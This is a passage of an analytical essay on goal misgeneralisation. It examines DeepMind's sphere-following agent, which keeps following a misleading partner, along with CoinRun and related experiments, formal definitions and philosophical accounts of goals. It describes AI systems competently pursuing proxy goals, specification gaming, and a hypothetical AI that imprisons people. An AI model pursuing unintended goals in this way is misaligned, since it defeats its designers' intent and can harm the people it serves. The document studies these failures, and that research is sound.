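# What counts as an agent's goal when it keeps pursuing a proxy against the evidence

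## An agent that follows a bad guide despite penalties

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained AI system competently pursues something its designers did not intend, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. Researchers who study this failure say the system has learned the wrong goal, but that description is open to dispute. The system might instead have the right goal and a mistaken view of how to reach it, or it might have nothing that should be called a goal. Philosophers have long debated similar questions about people and animals, chiefly what makes an inner state about one thing rather than another, and what makes such a state mistaken. One experiment provides a simple case for examining these questions.

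### Some terms from reinforcement learning

An agent here is a program that receives observations from an environment and returns actions. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The environment gives a numerical reward in response to the agent's actions, with negative rewards serving as penalties, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time.

The agent's policy, written π, is the learned mapping from what it has observed to what it does, or more exactly to a probability for each possible action. Starting from a state s₀, a policy has the value

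V_π(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E marks an average over chance. Training searches for a policy with a high value. If the agent cannot see everything that matters, the policy has to draw on the history of observations, so the agent needs a memory. In the experiment below the policy is a neural network, and training consists in changing the network's numerical parameters, its weights.

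The algorithm learns from training situations. People then run the finished agent in test situations, which may differ from anything in training. The intended goal is what the designers trained the agent to achieve and correctly rewarded. A proxy is a feature or outcome that accompanied the intended goal in training but may not always do so.

### The experiment

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind built a simulated three-dimensional world to study imitation, with bumpy ground, obstacles and a handful of coloured spheres. Each run of the game, or episode, has its own hidden cyclic order for entering the spheres. An avatar gains a point for entering the correct next sphere and loses a point for entering an incorrect one. The first sphere entered in an episode always earns a point, re-entering the sphere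 just left earns nothing, and after a mistake the game continues as if the sphere just entered were the first. Because the order can be followed in either direction, a blind guess at the order of n spheres succeeds with probability 2/(n−1)!, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

The agent scans its surroundings with a simulated laser sensor. Its network also receives the reward from the previous time step and has a memory that lasts through the episode. The input doesn't include the correct order, so the agent has to discover it, either by trying spheres and watching the score or by watching somebody who knows the order.

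In training, the agent usually had an expert partner, a scripted bot that had privileged access to the correct order and visited the spheres in that order. At each time step the partner had some probability of vanishing from view or reappearing, so an agent that could only follow would lose points whenever it was alone. The agent's reward depended only on its own visits, so following the partner did not in itself earn points.

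The team did, however, add an auxiliary loss, a second quantity to minimise during training while also seeking reward. The network had to predict the partner's position relative to the agent, and the loss was the gap between the predicted and true positions, set to zero while the partner was hidden. This trained the network to keep track of the partner, but not to follow it. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the later journal version of the work, that agents trained without this loss treated the partner as background noise and scored nothing.

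The trained agent, MEDAL-ADR, is named after the components of its training. ADR stands for automatic domain randomisation, which makes the tasks harder as the agent improves. The agent follows a partner round the spheres, remembers the route, and keeps to it after the partner has gone. Since every order is rewarded in both directions, Bhoopchand and colleagues (2022) could check whether the agent took its route from the partner. Over 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed ran in the direction the partner had shown. Without a partner to show the route, the agent could not solve the task.

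In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) then paired this agent with different scripted bots: the expert, a bot that acted at random, and an "anti-expert" that always headed for an incorrect next sphere. The partner no longer vanished during the episode. The worlds measured 32 by 32 metres and held five spheres and some scattered obstacles. The researchers ran each pairing with 100 random seeds.

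With the expert, the agent typically visits the spheres correctly at the first attempt. With the anti-expert, it kept following despite repeated penalties and scored far below a random policy. Doing nothing or acting at random usually yields a total of 0 or 1. By comparison, Bhoopchand and colleagues (2022) measured an average of 23.5 points, with a standard deviation of 3, for an expert bot on a five-sphere course of the same size but flat and free of obstacles. An agent that keeps up with a fast guide on a wrong route loses a point at nearly every sphere where it would otherwise have gained one, so its skill at following lowers its score.

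The agent still avoids obstacles and reaches sphere after sphere when it follows the anti-expert, so it has not simply broken down in an unfamiliar situation. It does break down when Shah and colleagues turn its observations upside down, and then it gets stuck in one place near the edge of the map.

The original paper already contained two versions of the failure. In one, the bot led correctly for 900 time steps and then began to go wrong, and the agent went wrong with it. In the other, the bot demonstrated an incorrect route for half the episode and vanished, and the agent kept taking that route alone. Both are plots of single episodes and so are weaker evidence than an average over 100 seeds, but the second shows that the behaviour outlasts the partner's presence, which the test with a permanent partner could not show. This persistence is ruinous behind an anti-expert but useful behind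 a clumsy expert. When the team added random noise to a correct expert's movements, which the agent had never encountered in training, it could still learn and recall the route until the noise passed 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, it succeeded only by following.

This failure appeared without any coaxing, according to the companion post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, although some of the same researchers' other demonstrations needed repeated adjustment before they gave clean results.

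### Two ways for a penalty to act

It may seem odd that an agent trained by reward and penalty should lose points for a whole episode and learn nothing from it. The oddity goes away once one asks where the penalty enters the system. Write θ for the network's weights, oₜ for what the sensor delivers at time t, and hₜ for the state of the memory. The agent then works roughly as follows:

hₜ = f_θ(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, rₜ₋₁), and the action aₜ comes from π_θ(· | hₜ).

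During training, the reward serves as a training signal for adjusting the network's weights, θ. The algorithm gathers many episodes, estimates which actions led to more reward, and shifts the weights to make those actions more probable. A penalty at this stage changes the agent whether or not the network uses the penalty's value as information.

At test time the weights θ are frozen, so the agent can adapt only through its memory of the current episode. The environment still issues penalties, but the network receives them only as rₜ₋₁, one input among many. A value of −1 for this input can lead the agent to stop following the guide only if the trained functions f_θ and π_θ make the memory state, and through it the next action, depend on the input in the right way.

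Whether an agent changes course when it observes a penalty therefore depends on its training. Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023) call their approach memory-based meta-learning, in which slow changes to the weights produce a network that can learn quickly within one episode while its weights stay fixed. The network may become able to learn some kinds of information this way and not others, and MEDAL-ADR clearly became able to learn demonstrated routes.

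Unfreezing the weights would not remove the problem. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* points out that any moment when a system acts can be treated as the test, and everything before it as training. An agent that kept learning alongside the anti-expert would presumably stop following it eventually, but it would act on its old policy until enough penalties had accumulated to change the weights. In some environments, the damage by then is permanent.

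### What training taught the agent about penalties

In a related training run with no expert, the agent learned to avoid the spheres altogether, because wrong entries lost it points and the right order was hard to find by chance. The penalty worked as a training signal here, but it taught the agent caution rather than the order of the spheres.

A second result came from a small, flat, empty world with four spheres, where the expert came and went but the tasks did not grow harder. To follow what happened one needs the team's measure of reliance on the partner, the cultural transmission score:

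CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E.

E is the expert's own score, and the A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. The metric is near 0 for an agent that makes no use of the expert, near 0.75 for one that follows perfectly but forgets at once, and near 1 for one that follows and remembers. In the small world, the metric rose to 0.75 and then towards 1, before falling back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had begun to try spheres and infer the correct cycle from the results without the expert's help, and it then ran the cycle more efficiently than the expert did.

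So the same basic method can produce an agent that uses penalties as information within an episode. MEDAL-ADR did not learn to do this, and its curriculum helps explain why. The curriculum widened the range of tasks when the CT score rose above a threshold and narrowed it when the score fell too low, which kept tasks at a difficulty where a partner was still useful. In a simpler run of this kind, where only the world size grew, Bhoopchand and colleagues (2022) observed that the agent no longer reached the experimental phase.

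MEDAL-ADR also never trained with a partner whose guidance it would have done better to reject. The curriculum varied the expert's speed and how often it disappeared, but the expert always visited the spheres in the right order. With a reliable expert, the policies "follow the partner" and "follow the partner unless following brings penalties" produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so the reward did not favour the more careful one. Any penalties the agent incurred with the expert present would have come mostly from its own slips, such as brushing against a wrong sphere on the way to the right one, and it could recover by returning to the expert's route. If training taught the agent any response to a penalty, it may have been to follow more closely, though this is an inference from the set-up and not a measured result.

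Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023) find it unsurprising that the agent kept following a wrong demonstration, because it had encountered only near-perfect experts. They propose training it with a mixture of partners, including noisy ones and ones with their own objectives, and expect that it would then learn whom to copy and when to explore alone.

### What counts as contrary evidence

This case is interesting because the agent keeps following its partner despite contrary evidence. Here, contrary evidence means information that has reached the network's inputs during the current episode and indicates that following no longer brings reward. This information counts even if the memory does not retain it, no later computation uses it, and the agent does not understand it. Facts that only the experimenters know, such as the label on the partner's script, do not count.

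The rules of the game imply that the anti-expert gives the agent plenty of such evidence. Suppose the five spheres are numbered 1 to 5 in the rewarded order, and the anti-expert leads the agent along 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The agent scores +1 for the first sphere and −1 for each of the others. There are twelve possible cycles at the outset, counting each order and its reverse as one. The penalty for going from 1 to 3 rules out every cycle in which they are neighbours, leaving six. The penalty for going from 3 to 5 leaves two, and the penalty for going from 5 to 2 leaves the correct one, so the agent has enough evidence to identify the order when its score is only −2.

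Someone who knows the rules can make that deduction, but a network cannot if its training never built the inference into its weights, however clear the numbers are. Shah and colleagues are right to add "in principle" when they remark that the agent could easily realise it is visiting the wrong locations. The agent could also have ended its losses in a much cruder way, by no longer entering spheres after a few penalties.

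A run of penalties is evidence against the claim that following the partner brings reward. By itself, it gives the agent a reason to stop following only if the agent was following for the sake of the reward or something the reward reflects. Whether it was doing so is in dispute.

### Three ways to describe the agent

There are at least three ways to describe the agent's behaviour. The first is that the agent has the intended goal, visiting the spheres in the correct order, but falsely believes that the partner is showing that order, so its mistake is about the means. The second is that the proxy has become its goal. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent this way, as competently pursuing the goal "follow the red agent", where red is the partner's colour in the paper's animation. The third is that the agent has a habit,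 a learned response that no longer depends on whether it produces its outcome or on that outcome's current value. On this description, seeing a partner triggers following, and remembering a route triggers repeating it, without the agent pursuing any further goal.

A false belief, a goal of following, or a habit could each explain why an agent follows the anti-expert while its score falls, but they lead to different predictions about what it would do next. If the agent has a false belief, information that corrects it should change the behaviour at once, so an agent that registered the true order would leave its partner and visit the spheres correctly. An agent whose goal is to follow should stay with the partner even when it has the order, and should find new ways to keep up if someone blocks the usual path. Habitual behaviour should be less flexible than either. It should depend on the cues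 that trigger it, persist while they are present even when it achieves nothing, and stop or go wrong when they change.

The choice of description also affects how an engineer would repair the agent. An engineer who suspects a false belief can leave the agent's aim alone and work on how it judges its partners and weighs penalties within an episode. If the aim itself is wrong, better judgement about partners and routes may only make the agent a more capable follower, so the engineer has to change what it pursues. If the agent is acting from habit, the engineer has to change the link between cue and response. Training with unreliable partners, as the DeepMind team proposed, might stop the agent from following bad guides whichever description is true. But if the retrained agent then met a kind of partner that the new training had also left out, its behaviour would still depend on which description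 had been true of it and on what the retraining had put in its place.

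## What research on goal misgeneralisation calls the agent's goal

When researchers say that the follower of the anti-expert has the wrong goal, they use "goal" in a technical sense that doesn't require the agent to want anything. Two papers defined this sense in 2022. Under one definition, an agent has a goal if its movements look more like those of a goal-seeker than like those of a mechanism with fixed responses. Under the other, it has whatever goals its behaviour accomplishes.

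### Agents and devices

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that has learned to maximise a reward function R and then meets situations unlike those in training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in these situations because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward function, R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective.

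To make "appears to optimise" precise, they borrow a test from earlier work by Orseau, McGill and Legg. An "agent" in this test is a policy that pursues some reward function, and a "device" is a policy that just maps inputs to outputs. Given a trajectory τ, a record of what the policy did and where that led, one works out how probable τ would be under each hypothesis:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

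p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

Here η_agt is a prior over possible reward functions R, and η_dev is a prior over possible devices d. The term p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that device d would produce the trajectory τ. A common choice is to make p_agt(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with the reward it collects. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate objective, η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

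A device can be any policy, so some device will always reproduce the behaviour exactly. The test favours the agent hypothesis only when a few reward functions account for behaviour that very few of the many possible devices would produce. It therefore compares how simply the two hypotheses explain the behaviour, and the result depends on the priors.

Langosco and colleagues tested the formula on a 20-by-20 grid, using trajectories they generated from simple rules. Some took the shortest path to the place where the goal used to be, ignoring its new position. Others wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The formula gave the first kind a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and the second kind 0.0674. So it sorts clear cases correctly, but the devices in this test could observe only the type of cell in front of them. A device that sensed the direction of the old goal could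 have headed there by following a very short rule.

The same difficulty arises with the anti-expert. The agent's reward is certainly low, but whether it counts as goal-directed depends on which reward functions and devices are considered. If every candidate reward is for reaching a fixed square on the grid, none fits an agent that follows a moving target. Adding a reward for staying close to the partner would favour the agent hypothesis, while adding the device "turn towards the partner and go round obstacles" would favour the device hypothesis. Neither team computed the two probabilities for this agent. Langosco and colleagues also concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments, and that systems with several agents don't fit naturally into the framework. Attributing a goal to the follower under this definition means claiming, without reference to the inside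 of the network, that a reward function explains its path better than a fixed rule does, given some choice of priors.

### Goals as tasks done well

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralisation that covers any learning system, including those that learn without rewards. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if it can be tuned to do the task well there, for example with a little extra training or a better prompt, and if this is quick compared with training a model from scratch. They call the model's behaviour consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the test setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition draws on the intentional stance, Dennett's strategy of predicting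 a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Shah and colleagues state that the definition doesn't require the model to have an inner representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue one.

The capability condition was added to the earlier definition to exclude models that fail only because they cannot do the intended task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests a language model that navigates grids, similarly warns that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal.

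The anti-expert case may not meet this condition. Shah and colleagues list the agent's relevant capabilities as traversing the environment and imitating another agent. But an agent with a bad guide also needs to work out the order of the spheres from its penalties, and this agent could not solve the task without a partner. It is "capable" in the defined sense only if further training would quickly teach it to explore, and Shah and colleagues don't report testing this. If that training took about as long as training a new agent, this would be a failure of capability under their definition. Related agents did learn to explore in a small, empty world, which is some reason to expect this one to learn quickly, but that task was much easier.

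It is easier to find another goal that fits the agent's behaviour, and there are several. Shah and colleagues call the misgeneralised goal "following its partner" in one place and "imitate demonstration" in another. These are different goals, because an agent whose partner has vanished can still repeat the demonstrated route but can't follow the partner. Even "lose as many points as possible" roughly fits what the agent does when paired with an anti-expert, though it doesn't fit the training episodes, in which the agent earned points. Requiring a goal to fit behaviour both in training and with the anti-expert, as the goals in their list of examples fit both settings, rules that one out but still leaves more than one candidate.

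### One set of choices, many goals

A toy example from the same paper shows how far behaviour can leave a goal open. A program learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by finding weights that reproduce her past choices. It gives each flight the score

w_cost · cost + w_stops · stops + w_night · night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and books the flight with the highest score. Alice strongly dislikes stops, and she also dislikes night flights and high prices, so her true weights for cost, stops and night are (−1, −5, −3).

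The program sees two of her choices. In one, she takes a direct night flight at a price of 7 over two flights with one stop each, a night flight at 4 and a day flight at 8. In the other, she takes a direct night flight at 8 over one-stop flights at 5 by night and 7 by day. Weights that reproduce both choices have to satisfy three inequalities:

w_stops ≤ 3 · w_cost

w_stops ≤ w_night − w_cost

w_stops ≤ w_night + w_cost

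Alice's true weights satisfy them, because −5 is below −3, −2 and −4. But so do the weights (1, −5, 2), which describe somebody who likes expensive flights at night, because −5 is also below 3, 1 and 3. A strong dislike of stops is enough to explain both choices, so they reveal very little about Alice's attitude to price or time of day. If the program has learned the second set of weights and must choose between a cheap day flight and an expensive night flight, both direct, it will book the night flight, which Alice likes less.

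This program's explicit goal consists of three numbers that anyone can read, but its behaviour doesn't determine what they are. Further choices would rule out many alternatives, but as Shah and colleagues note, weights of (0.999, −5, 2) fit the program's behaviour in the test as well as (1, −5, 2) do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) generalises the problem. It defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals when behaviour there cannot distinguish them, and proves that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralisation.

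### The first experiments

The first demonstrations used modified versions of simple video games whose levels a program generates at random. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

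Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it a little less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. Shah and colleagues found no sign of this when they repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it hit the coin only by accident. When, during training, they varied the coin's position over the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to find it anywhere.

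"Reach the end of the level" is ambiguous, because the agent might be moving right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

The training method also used a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation and helps the algorithm judge the actions of the policy, or actor. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference. In the test with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, but the actor kept moving. The two components shared most of their visual processing, yet the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall. Both definitions attribute the actor's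 proxy to the agent, because only the actor produces behaviour. Someone who defines a goal as what a system values might choose the critic's proxy instead.

In a maze game, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. It kept relying on location even when the cheese's position varied in training, until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. In another version, which tested colour against shape, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way.

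The proxy in Keys and Chests, collecting keys, is a means to the intended goal, much as following the partner is in the sphere game. The agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth collecting every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many it is carrying.

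Shah and colleagues added examples in which the intended goal and the proxy are less sharply separated. In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. A shield destroys the monster that runs into it and is used up. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters about and then concentrate on apples. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. In training they had earned points for apples and never for picking up shields, so they had the information needed to distinguish the two goals. Their behaviour fell partway between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like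 those trained on 200-step episodes.

The last example involves no reinforcement learning. The team gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the two unknown values. The model correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied, although the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralised goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. Their definition permits this description, since the model does that task well, but it adds little to the observation that the model asks a question first.

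These experiments show that the failure is possible, and not how common it is. Its discoverers designed most of them to produce it.

### Why a proxy wins

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation has two prerequisites. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but not later. Both are common in realistic tasks, so what the agent learns to pursue depends largely on which solutions are easiest for the network and algorithm to learn. The researchers expect proxies to be easier to learn when they involve simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. The partner in the sphere game seems a good candidate for such a proxy, since the agent can observe it much of the time and the auxiliary loss trained the network to track it, whereas the agent gets points only at the spheres.

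Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how rare the revealing situations can be before training may leave the agent pursuing the proxy. They call a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy perfectly can lose the agent more than some amount C of intended reward. In non-distinguishing levels, every policy that is perfect for the proxy is also perfect for the intended goal. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues only the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best possible average, so if α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the proxy policy. If a larger fraction β of levels are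 distinguishing after deployment, some such policy falls short of the best possible average there by more than βC.

The alternative they propose is to train for the smallest worst-case regret. The regret of a policy π in a level ℓ is the gap between what it achieves and what the best policy would have achieved there:

G(π; ℓ) = max_π′ V(π′; ℓ) − V(π; ℓ)

An adversary chooses levels on which the current policy has high regret, and the policy then trains on those levels. A policy that ignores the intended goal has high regret on distinguishing levels, so the adversary will select them even if they were rare at first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of the best average reward on any mixture of the available levels.

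They then compared the methods in three grid mazes modelled on the earlier games. With random sampling of levels, agents pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing in two of the mazes, and about 1 per cent in the third, so the 2 per cent that sufficed in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Training on high-regret levels usually did better. With exact regret calculations, the most flexible version did well even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. In practice the algorithm has to estimate regret from the best score seen so far. This estimate was inaccurate in Keys and Chests, where high scores in distinguishing levels rarely occur by chance, and the same version did worse there than random sampling.

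The MEDAL-ADR agent never trained with a bad guide, so its α was 0. An adversary could have helped only if it changed the partner's behaviour as well as the terrain and the order of the spheres. Even the best policy would then lose some points while exploring, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to loosen their guarantee to allow for this unavoidable regret.

These results concern policies that behave as if they pursued the proxy, and predicting which proxy an agent will favour is a further problem. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied it by training 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, some with a single target and others with two in succession. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, recording which object it reached first in each of 100 episodes per pair. For each agent,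 they fitted a score to every object using a model in which the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs, so the preferences were largely coherent although nothing in training had required that. Shape influenced the choices more than colour did, the reverse of the earlier maze result. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, so an agent's latest target was a poor guide to its preferences.

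This method describes an agent by its choices across many situations instead of by a single label such as "wants yellow things", and so rules out many of the goals that a single test leaves open. An equivalent study of the anti-expert case would vary the partner, the route and the penalties separately.

### Correct feedback that leaves the goal open

Goal misgeneralisation differs from specification gaming, in which a system does well by the standard of faulty feedback while doing something its designers didn't want. A system that misgeneralises does badly by the standard of its training reward. The feedback it received was correct but underspecified, so more than one goal fitted it.

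Shah and colleagues relate the two failures to three kinds of objective, adapting a scheme by Ortega, Maini and colleagues. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind. The design objective is what they build into the training, such as a reward function, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming, or outer misalignment, is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives. Goal misgeneralisation, or inner misalignment, is a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives. In the sphere game, the points reward exactly what the designers want, so the only mismatch is between the design objective and the revealed objective, which is to go where the partner goes. As the flight example suggests, there may be no single revealed objective, and Shah and colleagues accept that the objective that best describes a system can change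 with its environment.

Behaviour alone can't always show whether a model misgeneralised or was trained on faulty feedback. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. If its training contained few harmful requests, it may have misgeneralised by learning to be informative whatever the request. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, and if they preferred harmful answers of this sort, the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the case open because settling it would require knowing the ratings.

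### How low is "low reward"?

The definition by Langosco and colleagues requires low reward in the test. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that this definition never specifies what the reward should be low compared with. They add that Shah and colleagues set no formal reference value either, but do show a random policy's scores in two examples.

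Whether an agent's performance counts as low depends on what it is compared with. In CoinRun, an agent that does nothing scores 0, while one that runs past the coin sometimes hits it by accident, so the second agent's score is low only compared with what a better agent would achieve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use that comparison when they measure regret, and their constant C is the threshold for how large a shortfall has to be before it counts. Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent can fall short of the best and still be useful. They propose comparing its performance with the value of what would happen if nobody deployed an agent, which they call the baseline value. They add a second reference point to grade how bad a harmful outcome is, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences.

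The objection shows a gap in the definitions, but it does little to weaken the anti-expert case. The follower's reward there is far below that of a random policy, an idle policy or any competent explorer, so it counts as low by each of these standards.

### Does "misgeneralisation" assume too much?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects to the term "misgeneralisation" in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023). He imagines two AI systems that tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. One is pursuing its own version of happiness and, once it is powerful enough, locks everyone in cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other was never pursuing happiness. Its kindness came from a balance of other goals, such as desires for energy and memory, and new circumstances upset that balance. Soares thinks the term is misleading for both systems, especially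 the second. When primates became clever enough to invent condoms, he argues, they weren't extending a concept of genetic fitness in the wrong direction, because they hardly had that concept and weren't optimising for it. The distinction matters to him because fixing the first system means giving it a better concept of happiness, while fixing the second means getting it to care about happiness at all.

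In the discussion below the post, Steven Byrnes replies that "generalisation" is a neutral name for an agent receiving rewards in some situations and then acting in others, and that the "mis" expresses the programmer's standard, as when she says that her software did the wrong thing. Another commenter thinks the word still suggests a natural, correct way to generalise, and tentatively proposes "malgeneralization" instead. According to a further reply, what misgeneralises is the behavioural goal, which observers ascribe to a system to model what it does, rather than an innate goal.

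One of the CoinRun researchers, who also takes part, says that if the designers rewarded the first system for making people happy, it is still doing well by its training objective, and the failure is misspecification. He admits that his team's definition has flaws. An agent's inner goal might concern things that the training environment doesn't contain, and it is questionable to apply a reward function outside the situations it was written for. The second worry hardly affects the sphere game, because its rules still award the right points whoever the partner is.

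Byrnes's reply is enough to defend the word. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, nothing in training favoured shape over colour, so only the designers' intention could make either choice a mistake. But on this reading, "goal misgeneralisation" describes a pattern of behaviour without explaining it. A false belief, a goal of following or a habit could each lead the agent along the same path behind the anti-expert, and each definition would classify that path the same way regardless of the cause.

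## A wrong goal, a false belief or a habit

The follower's persistence is the most obvious reason for saying that it has the wrong goal. If it cared about the order of the spheres, one might think, it would not stay behind the same guide while losing points at sphere after sphere. With X standing for visiting the spheres in the correct order, the argument runs as follows:

1. If an agent wants X and learns that what it is doing fails to bring about X, it will do something else.
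2. This agent had evidence that following its partner failed to bring about X.
3. It kept following.
4. So it does not want X.

Line 3 is an observation, and line 2 is true in the sense that the penalties reached the network's inputs. But line 1 is about what an agent learns, so the conclusion follows only if the agent took in the evidence.

Line 1 is also too strong. Someone who learns that the road home is closed may stay in the queue because she knows no other road. The follower can't work out the order without a partner, so if it wants to visit the spheres correctly, it may have nothing better to try. Standing still would save points but wouldn't lead to correct visits either. Its failure to stop therefore counts more against a desire for points than against a desire to visit the spheres in order.

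A more careful version of line 1 would require that the agent wants X, has learned that its current method fails, knows of a better one, and reasons well enough to act on all this. If the agent persists, we can then infer that at least one of these conditions is unmet, but not which one. Even if the agent doesn't want X, it may not want to follow its partner as an end in itself. It might follow to serve some other goal, or with no goal at all.

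### Direction of fit

The argument is persuasive despite these gaps because bad news affects beliefs and desires differently. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe's example, in *Intention* (1957), is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the shopping list, the man bought the wrong things, but if they don't match the detective's record, the record is wrong. Beliefs are like the record because they should change to match the world, while desires are like the list because they move an agent to change the world.

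In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), Michael Smith restated this as a difference in what the two states tend to do. A belief that p tends to disappear when the subject perceives that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to persist and disposes the subject to bring p about.

By this standard, a state that keeps the agent following its partner through a long run of penalties looks more like a desire than a belief. But a belief in Smith's sense gives way when the agent perceives that it is false, and a value of −1 at one of the network's inputs is not yet a perception that the partner is going the wrong way. To count as a desire, the state must also dispose the agent to do whatever would bring about what it desires, and a fixed link between seeing a partner and moving towards it might not do that.

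An agent can also want something either as a means or for its own sake. Someone who wants to catch a particular bus because it goes to the station will stop wanting to catch it on learning that it goes elsewhere, but a bus enthusiast who just wants to ride it will not. Similarly, an agent might want to follow its partner as a means to correct visits, or for its own sake. Evidence about where the partner leads bears directly on the belief that following works, and therefore on the desire to follow as a means. It bears only indirectly on a desire to follow for its own sake, for instance by showing that the agent can't satisfy both that desire and another.

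A final desire to follow explains the persistence well, because it would survive the penalties. But a desire predicts behaviour only together with beliefs. Bennett (1991) argues in *How to read minds in behavior* that what an animal does shows what it wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. So we also need to ask what the follower would have to believe if it had the intended goal.

### How long a false belief could last

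Suppose the agent believes that its partner is reliable and revises this belief as probability theory requires. The figures below are invented for illustration, and are not measurements of anything in the network. The agent starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the partner is reliable. At each sphere, the probability of a penalty is 0.01 if the partner is reliable and 0.8 if it is not, independently each time. After n penalties in a row, the odds in favour of reliability are

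999 × (0.01 / 0.8)ⁿ = 999 / 80ⁿ.

One penalty lowers the odds to about 12.5 to 1, and a second to about 0.16 to 1, so the agent should then think the partner is probably unreliable. After three, the odds are more than 500 to 1 against reliability. To favour reliability after ten penalties, the agent would have needed prior odds above 80¹⁰, or about 10¹⁹ to 1. Experience could hardly justify such confidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from repeated cases, gives an agent that has met N good partners and no bad ones odds of about N to 1 that the next will be good.

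So a false belief of this kind would not last long in an agent that learned from its penalties. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the penalties are independent, though. Suppose that one episode in a thousand with a reliable partner is a bad one, in which the agent itself keeps blundering into the wrong spheres and incurs penalties with probability 0.8. Then

P(n penalties | reliable) = 0.999 × 0.01ⁿ + 0.001 × 0.8ⁿ,

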